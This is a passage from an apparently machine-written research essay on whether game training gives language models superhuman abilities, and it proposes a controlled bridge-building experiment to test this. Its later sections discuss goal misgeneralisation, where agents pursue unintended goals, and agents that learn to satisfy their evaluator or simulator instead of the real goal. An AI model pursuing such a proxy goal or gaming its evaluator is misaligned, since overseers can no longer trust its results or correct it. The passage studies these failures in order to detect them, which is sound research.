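ViGaL meets the newness and attribution conditions about as well as the SPIRAL models do, but its training included some mathematical advice. The instructions for Snake contained tips written by GPT-4o, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score by 1.7 points with this advice and by 0.3 points without it, so most of this small gain may have come from the advice.

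### Do games only draw out what the model already knew?

Playing noughts and crosses or Snake doesn't teach a model algebra or how to find the area of a triangle, so a model that solves more of these problems afterwards must already have had the relevant knowledge. The main objection to these results is therefore that the games may only teach a model to use its existing abilities or to present its answers in the expected form.

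The SPIRAL results give some support to this objection. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, but the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4. We would expect this if the base models mainly learned things from the games that they could also learn from ordinary later training.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *GameSmith*. They had language models write 26 new two-player games and added them to SPIRAL's three. A larger model played these games against itself while writing out its reasoning, and smaller models learned to imitate it. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models learned from the larger model's solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems, or from its play in SPIRAL's games alone. All the copies received the same amount of training text. The scores are averages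 over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's three games | All 29 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Training on ordinary problems improved Qwen3-4B about 90% as much as training on games did, so most of the benefit seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. About 1,000 recorded games produced almost all of Qwen3-4B's gain, which suggests that the model learned a way of working more than it learned new knowledge. SPIRAL's games did not help Mistral-Nemo, so their value also depends on the model.

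Li and colleagues then trained the models further with self-play. With SPIRAL's games and method, this added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, far less than the 10.5 points in the best original result. The two sets of benchmarks differ, but self-play seems to help much less once a model has learned to write out its reasoning.

Games probably teach the model more than the right answer format. Xie and colleagues trained another copy of their model on Snake with random moves marked as correct, while still rewarding it for using the right format. Its average score across mathematics, geometry and questions about 3D scenes rose only from 49.1 to 49.4, whereas training with the correct moves raised the average to 62.3. Snake also helped more with coordinates, and the rotation puzzle with angles and lengths, but a better answer format should have helped with all of them.

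Improvement also depends on the opponent. In SPIRAL, models that played against random opponents did not improve, and models that played against a fixed opponent improved less than those that played against themselves. If the games only taught a format, almost any opponent should have been enough. But these controls don't show that the models gained a new ability, since a good opponent could also be better at drawing out an ability they already had.

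#### Better at solving, or able to solve more?

Giving a model many attempts at each problem can help to separate the two. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of whether skills transfer to mathematics from logic puzzles instead of games. After training on puzzles alone, a model solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 16% before, so the training did more than improve the model's first attempt.

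Solving more problems within 32 attempts after training doesn't prove that the model could not have solved the additional problems before. Suppose it originally solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training raised this to once in 20. Its chance of success within 32 attempts would rise from 3% to 81%, even though it could already solve the problem. Testing the original model with thousands of attempts per problem would show more clearly whether training added new abilities. This question is also unsettled for training on mathematics and code, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026).

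#### Do more games help?

Training on more varied games seems to help modestly. With the number of recorded games fixed, Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's average from 59.1 to 63.5 by using 23 families of games instead of 4. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks. It scored 63.5% on the benchmark Reasoning Gym, higher than its base model and copies trained on mathematics or code. However, Reasoning Gym includes puzzles and games, so it is closer to the training tasks than a mathematics exam is.

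Training a model to win a game can also teach it things that are useful only in that game. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of learning that a king beats a queen at cards. The researchers therefore gave extra reward for reasoning that looked likely to apply outside the game, and they report strong gains in mathematics and programming. This may be a better way to train, but it makes the gains harder to attribute to the game itself, because part of the reward comes from a judgement about what will be useful elsewhere.

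The evidence suggests that games can teach a model to use its knowledge better, but there is little sign that they supply that knowledge. Such an improvement can satisfy the attribution condition, but it limits what games alone could achieve. A model asked to design a new bridge might check more cases because it had played poker, but it would have to learn about steel and loads elsewhere.

### The human limit outside games

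None of these results exceeds the human limit on the outside task, and most are far below it. After SPIRAL training, Qwen3-4B scored 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, up from 9.6%. The strongest model in the study reached 54.1%, while the best students can answer every question. ViGaL averaged 50.6 in mathematics, below another AI model of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 56.4 on the same tests.

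A perfect score on the AIME would only match the best human result, and the robot tests have a similar ceiling. Training on games could in principle enable a model to outperform people on harder problems, but these tests could show at most that it was faster or cheaper.

The models in these experiments were all small, most with about ten billion parameters or fewer. Larger models would surely score higher both before and after game training, but in SPIRAL the model with the highest score before game training gained the least. If that pattern holds for larger models, game training will add the least to those most likely to outperform people in mathematics.

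## A test that would establish the claim

To test newness, superiority and attribution together, researchers need to compare several versions of the model on a new task with no maximum score. Building a bridge with a large crew would work, because it involves both design and coordination.

Suppose the bridge has to cross a gorge in a simulated world. An agent or a team of people directs a crew of workers, with a fixed stock of parts and two hours to build. Workers see only what is near them, carry one part at a time and get in each other's way on narrow paths. After two hours, the simulator adds weight to the bridge until it collapses. The score is the weight the bridge held, as a percentage of what the best human team's bridge held at the same site. An agent that scores above 100 has therefore outperformed the best human team.

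The workers are simple programs that sometimes misread an order or leave without warning. Real players would be closer to the original claim about ten thousand people, but nobody could gather thousands of equally skilled people for every run. The same programs can work for every leader. A follow-up with a few hundred volunteers could test whether the result also holds for people.

### Stating the claim in advance

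Before the test, the researchers publish a precise prediction. They might write: "An agent whose game training involved at most 20 players and no load-bearing structures will lead 2,500 workers in building bridges that hold more weight than the best human team's. It will do so on its first attempt at each site. It will also score at least 10 points more than the same model after equal training on non-game data."

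The details about training specify how the task is new. "The best human team" specifies which of the four grades of "beyond human" is meant, and "first attempt" rules out practice on the site. The 10-point margin is needed because a large enough experiment can detect a difference too small to matter.

Naming one crew size prevents the researchers from testing several and reporting the best. If a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work at each of five sizes, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

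*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) gives an example of such preparation. The study tested whether language models could write programs and neural networks to play 20 unpublished games. Lehmann wrote down four hypotheses before collecting data, dated every later change to the plan, and labelled a part added after the first results as exploratory. Three of the games had helped shape the plan, so Lehmann also reports the main results without them.

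### Creating the tasks after training ends

The developers freeze the agent's weights before anyone creates the test tasks. Otherwise the tasks could end up in the training data, or the developers could choose training games to suit the tasks, as Script2Play partly did with public benchmarks. People outside the development team write the tasks and keep them private until the test is over.

The test needs many kinds of building task. In one, ropes might stretch when wet, and in another, the river might rise during construction. Twenty kinds of task with one site each are more informative than one kind with twenty sites, because those sites might differ only trivially.

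Nobody should be able to drop a task because the agent being tested does badly at it. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to turn 568 web games into test environments with 3,436 tasks, has a suitable rule. After planning a game's tasks, the coding agent may remove one only if it cannot implement it, and may not make a hard task easier.

Faulty tasks are a problem, though. When Jiang and colleagues rebuilt 20 games as a test, 65% of the tasks worked correctly at first. Letting other agents play them and report faults raised this to 72%, so more than a quarter were still faulty. For the bridge, people and programs that take no other part in the experiment should try out every site before its results are used as evidence.

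Some tasks may also be too easy to show anything. Lehmann measured how often a player could win without looking at the screen. Replaying a plan from the most similar practice level succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and repeating a fixed pattern of one or two actions succeeded in 3.9%. Lehmann would have excluded any game in which either method reached 50%. The equivalent check for the bridge is to use one standard design and one fixed schedule of orders at every site. If that often produces a strong bridge, the sites require little design or leadership.

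### Raising the size past the human limit

The researchers should first vary crew size and gorge width separately. They might keep the gorge at 20 metres and raise the crew from 20 workers to 100, 500, 2,500 and 10,000, then keep the crew at 20 and widen the gorge, and finally increase both. This would show whether an agent that fails at the largest sites has trouble with long bridges, large crews or the combination. Putting 10,000 workers at a narrow gorge is also a good test of leadership, because the agent has to leave most of them idle.

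Human teams take the same steps. Their bridges will probably get stronger as the crew grows, until the leaders can no longer keep track of everyone. The researchers should keep enlarging the crews well past that point. If the agent's bridges kept getting stronger while the human ones did not, that would be far more convincing than a narrow lead at a single crew size. Comparing each crew's efficiency with that of a smaller crew would show whether the agent makes better use of the extra workers.

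Loading each bridge until it collapses avoids a cap on the score. The human result must also leave room for improvement, so the researchers should replace any site where a proven bound shows that people have come within a few per cent of the best possible bridge.

At the largest sizes, every human bridge may collapse under its own weight. The percentage score would then be undefined, so the researchers should report the agent's result in tonnes. They should also give the human teams more planning time before concluding that the task is beyond them.

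#### Giving people tools and time

The human teams should include structural engineers, programmers and people who have led large groups in games. They get several weeks to practise on similar tasks, a week to plan for each site, and prize money for strong bridges. They can use design software, the simulator and programs that assign jobs to workers. They have the same two hours for construction as the agent.

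Qualifying rounds select the five best teams, and the highest score any of them achieves at a site becomes the human limit there. Using the highest of five scores slightly favours the humans, because the winning team at each site may have been lucky, but an agent with superior ability should still beat that score.

Whether the teams may use general AI models is harder to decide. Excluding the models would set the human limit below what engineers can achieve with them, but allowing them means the result partly measures the models. The researchers could test both kinds of team, but they should say beforehand which one counts. If the claim is about what people can achieve in practice, they should count the teams that have every available tool except the agent under test.

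### The four arms

An experiment's *arms* are the groups it compares. This one needs four:

| Arm | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Base model | Shows what the model could do before the additional training |
| Base model with game training | Is the agent under test |
| Base model with equal training on non-game data | Shows what additional training would have achieved without games |
| Human teams | Set the human limit |

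As an invented example, suppose the base model scores 20%, the game-trained agent 45% and the model with non-game training 40%. The agent has improved by 25 points over its base model, but non-game training would have added 20 of them anyway. Only 5 points are due to the games. If *V*(*c*, *x*) is the score of the model with non-game training, the calculation is

*V*(*g*, *x*) − *V*(*b*, *x*) = [*V*(*c*, *x*) − *V*(*b*, *x*)] + [*V*(*g*, *x*) − *V*(*c*, *x*)]

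25 = 20 + 5

The attribution condition compares the agent only with its base model, so a 1-point improvement from any kind of training would satisfy it. A stricter version requires *V*(*g*, *x*) > *V*(*c*, *x*). The agent in this example is also far below the human limit, at 45%. If the scores were instead 100%, 125% and 120%, the agent would have beaten the best human team, but so would the model without game training, and the games would account for only 5 points of the agent's improvement.

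Including a matched arm can greatly change an experiment's conclusion. In Li and colleagues' tests of reasoning, training on ordinary problems gave Qwen3-4B about 90% of the improvement that training on games did, and it helped Mistral-Nemo more than games did. Jiang and colleagues' trained model got 31.2% of the way through tasks in 50 unseen games on average, compared with 14.3% for its base model. A matched arm would show how much of that 17-point gain other training could have produced.

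#### What counts as equal training

Li and colleagues matched the teacher model, the answer format and the amount of text. Their non-game data came from eight collections of problems with known answers, and 43% of it was competition mathematics. A poor choice of comparison data would have made the games look far better. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the game moves without the written reasoning, its average score fell to 28.8. If that had been the only comparison, the games would have seemed to add 33.7 points.

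For the bridge, the non-game data should therefore be as useful as possible. The comparison agent could train on problems in planning, programming and engineering, using the same method and amount of computing as the game-trained agent. Its data should also include practice at reading reports and sending orders through the test software. Otherwise, the game-trained agent might win just because it knows how to use the controls.

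Additional training can raise scores even when the training signal is worthless. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic scoring, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training with correct ones. Models from two other families gained little from random rewards or got worse, and researchers disagree about why. One possible reason is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included the test, since the model could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text.

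Two versions of one model can respond differently to the same training. In an experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one gained more on average. All three AI arms must therefore start from the same version of the base model. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with a different base model, and train each arm several times in case one run is unusually lucky.

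### Controls for harness, search and prior knowledge

All three AI arms should use the same harness, since changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. The researchers should then repeat the test with a second, simpler harness. If the agent beats the other models with only one of the two, the result applies to that combination of agent and harness, and the game-trained policy alone may explain little of its advantage.

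An agent could also win by trying thousands of designs in the simulator before construction begins. This is fair in a comparison with human teams, who also do it, but it makes it harder to tell whether game training led to the win, because the search may have found the design with little help from that training. Each AI arm should have the same computing budget and number of simulated trials, and attempt the task both with and without search. A simple program that makes random changes to a design and keeps the improvements should get the same number of trials. The agent's weights must stay fixed throughout, because updating them would amount to practice on the test.

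Lehmann's results show how much search and simulation can matter. The four strongest language models wrote programs that succeeded in 85% to 97% of attempts at unseen levels without feedback. When the programs had to choose each move within a short time limit and without search or simulation, they succeeded in 40%.

Prior knowledge is harder to control for, since the base model will have read about real bridges. One method is to disguise the task. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports tests of language models on obfuscated versions of games. The researchers could similarly rename every part of the bridge and change how it looks. If the agent's score then drops sharply, it was probably relying on familiar names or images. They could also change a physical property, such as making long beams weaker than usual. An agent that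 understands the simulated world should change its design, while one that has memorised a good bridge will tend to build it again.

A further control tests whether the agent is leading the crew. The researchers can keep resending the workers' first-minute reports throughout the run, in place of new ones. An agent that does just as well with these old reports is following a fixed plan. Lehmann ran a similar check on the networks that the strongest models had written. The networks succeeded in 33% to 56% of attempts at unseen levels with a live view of the game, but only 5% to 7% when the image stayed frozen at the start.

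### How many runs are enough

Suppose a run counts as a success if the agent's bridge holds more than the best human one. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in *n* independent runs is *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes | Runs | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
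| 5 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.86 |

An agent with a true success rate of 0.86 would have about a 5% chance of winning 20 times in a row, so 20 straight wins make a lower rate unlikely. A single success, like that of the four Gemini agents in Minecraft, is consistent with a success rate as low as 0.05. One failure in 20 runs reduces the lower bound from 0.86 to 0.78.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent built twenty bridges at one site, that would show it is reliable there, but it might be using a trick that works only at that site. Lehmann therefore averages all the runs within each game and treats the game as a single observation. With 20 different kinds of building task, the bound of 0.86 would apply to tasks of that general sort.

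Showing that game training improved the agent's performance may require many more tasks than showing that the agent outperforms human teams. In the invented example, the game-trained agent led the model with non-game training by 5 points. If this lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, 20 tasks would give a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 12 points. The games might therefore have contributed nothing, or more than the 10 points in the original claim. Eighty tasks would narrow the interval to about 1.7 to 8.3 points, and the researchers could then conclude that the games helped, but by less than they had predicted. The human teams would not need to attempt the 60 extra tasks if the researchers compared the two models' bridges directly.

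### When a failed score hides ability

An agent that knows how to build a strong bridge might still score zero because it misunderstands how to send an order, runs out of time while writing a long plan, or refuses the task. Lehmann counts refusals and incomplete replies as failures, but also reports scores that exclude them to show how much difference they make.

Unfamiliar graphics can have the same effect. Lehmann trained networks by example on a set of levels, and they solved 92% of them with the graphics used in training. When the game drew the same levels in a new way, success fell to 13%. The networks had learned moves that worked on those levels but could no longer apply them. The low score is a valid measure of how they cope with new graphics, but it would be a poor measure of whether they could solve the levels.

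The researchers should watch recordings of the failures and check for faults in the simulator. They could also give the agent a few minutes to practise with the controls on an unrelated job, such as moving a pile of stones. If it then builds much better bridges, the controls were the main problem. These later results would help explain the failure, but they shouldn't replace the original score, because the researchers could then keep adjusting the test until the agent passed.

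### When a good score hides a wrong goal

An agent can also do well while pursuing a goal that its developers never intended. High scores in CoinRun had left it unclear whether agents were looking for the coin or just running to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin. Their trained agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

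Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. To find out more, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another of their experiments, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but received a reward only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Similarly, if gathering resources always helped a game-trained agent in its training games, it might keep workers at the gorge digging up stone that the bridge doesn't need.

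#### Sites that separate two goals

To detect a wrong goal, the researchers need tasks where it leads to different behaviour from the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, "go to the corner" is almost as good a goal as "go to the cheese". Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show which goal the mouse has learned.

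If 1% of training mazes place the cheese away from the corner, and scores run from 0 to 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore produce a mouse that seeks either the cheese or the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead choose training mazes with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on more of those mazes. In their experiments, this made wrong goals less common but did not always prevent them.

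For the bridge, the test should include sites where a wrong goal the agent could plausibly have learned would produce a bad result. At one site, the tallest possible structure might be weak, and at another, gathering all the stone would leave no time to build. Researchers could tell whether the agent had made either mistake without knowing the best possible design.

#### Predicting which goal an agent carries over

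Choosing those sites would be easier if researchers could predict an agent's goals from its training. Brown and Young (2026) attempted this with 298 maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent had trained to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, and many had then trained on a second object. Brown and Young had every agent choose between objects in 276 new pairs. They used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score, and its choices were surprisingly consistent, with the scores predicting which object it would usually choose in about 90% of the other pairs.

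Their method assigns a value to each colour and shape and adds them up. If an object's total value is *v*, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it before time runs out, when it is the only object in the maze, is

*e*^*v* / (1 + *e*^*v*)

Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total is high enough. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose training stops at a total of 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on a red cross learns a value of 2 for red and 2 for crosses. If it then trains on a blue cross, the total starts at 2 because crosses are already worth 2, and training adds 1 each to blue and crosses. The blue cross is now worth 4, but the red cross is worth 5, so the agent prefers its old goal to its new one.

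Brown and Young found both effects in real agents. Old preferences survived later training, and a feature shared by both goals grew stronger at the expense of the new one. Their full method also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others, as shapes generally were than colours. They fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, and it could predict the preferences of agents trained in two.

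The method might help the researchers list goals that an agent could carry over from its games, especially since many agents are trained in several stages. But Brown and Young tested only one type of network in simple mazes, with at most two training stages. Nobody knows whether the method would work for a language model trained on hundreds of games.

#### Goals that people cannot judge

A wrong goal is easy to see in CoinRun, where the agent runs past the coin. It would be much harder to recognise in an agent that directs ten thousand workers or designs an unfamiliar kind of bridge. An odd decision might be part of a plan that people don't understand, just as some of AlphaZero's best moves surprised grandmasters, but it might also be a mistake or a sign of a different goal.

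The simulator's score may not establish the claim either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in theory that an agent may learn to predict its evaluator's judgement instead of learning to be honest, even if that judgement was always correct in training. Similarly, an agent could learn to build what the simulator rates as strong instead of what is strong. The two would differ only when the simulator was wrong, and people might be unable to tell when it was.

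The researchers could test the agent without understanding its designs by changing its instructions. At the same site, they could ask for the strongest possible bridge, then for one that holds 50 tonnes with as few parts as possible. If the agent builds the same bridge both times, it is probably not pursuing the goal it was given. They could also test the bridges in a second simulator and build physical models of a few. Tests at small sites that people fully understand are useful too, but an agent that behaves well there might still pursue a different goal at a larger site.

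### Results that would refute or weaken the claim

A single experiment can refute the published claim about this agent, its training and these tasks, but it cannot prove that no game-trained agent will ever succeed. The result would count against the claim if the agent's average score at the chosen crew size were clearly below 100 after the researchers had checked for faults and problems with the controls. An average of 70 with a confidence interval from 60 to 80 would be clear enough, but an average of 95 with an interval from 70 to 120 would require more runs.

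The claim would also fail if the agent beat the human teams but game training contributed too little. If its lead over the model with non-game training had a confidence interval from −2 to 6 points, the researchers could rule out the 10 points they had predicted. An interval from −2 to 12 would be inconclusive. Success would not support the claim if it disappeared in a second simulator or if the private test tasks were in the training data.

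Other results would support something less than the original claim:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The agent equals the best human bridges at lower cost | It is cheaper than people, but no more capable |
| It beats the model with non-game training, but not the human teams | Game skills transfer to the new task, below the human limit |
| It beats people only after practising on the test tasks | Game training may speed up later learning |
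| It beats people only with extensive search | The combination of agent and search is superhuman |
| It beats people only at crew sizes found in its training games | It can design better bridges, but its leadership does not extend to larger crews |
| It beats people with program workers, but not with volunteers | It can coordinate programs better than people can, but not human players |
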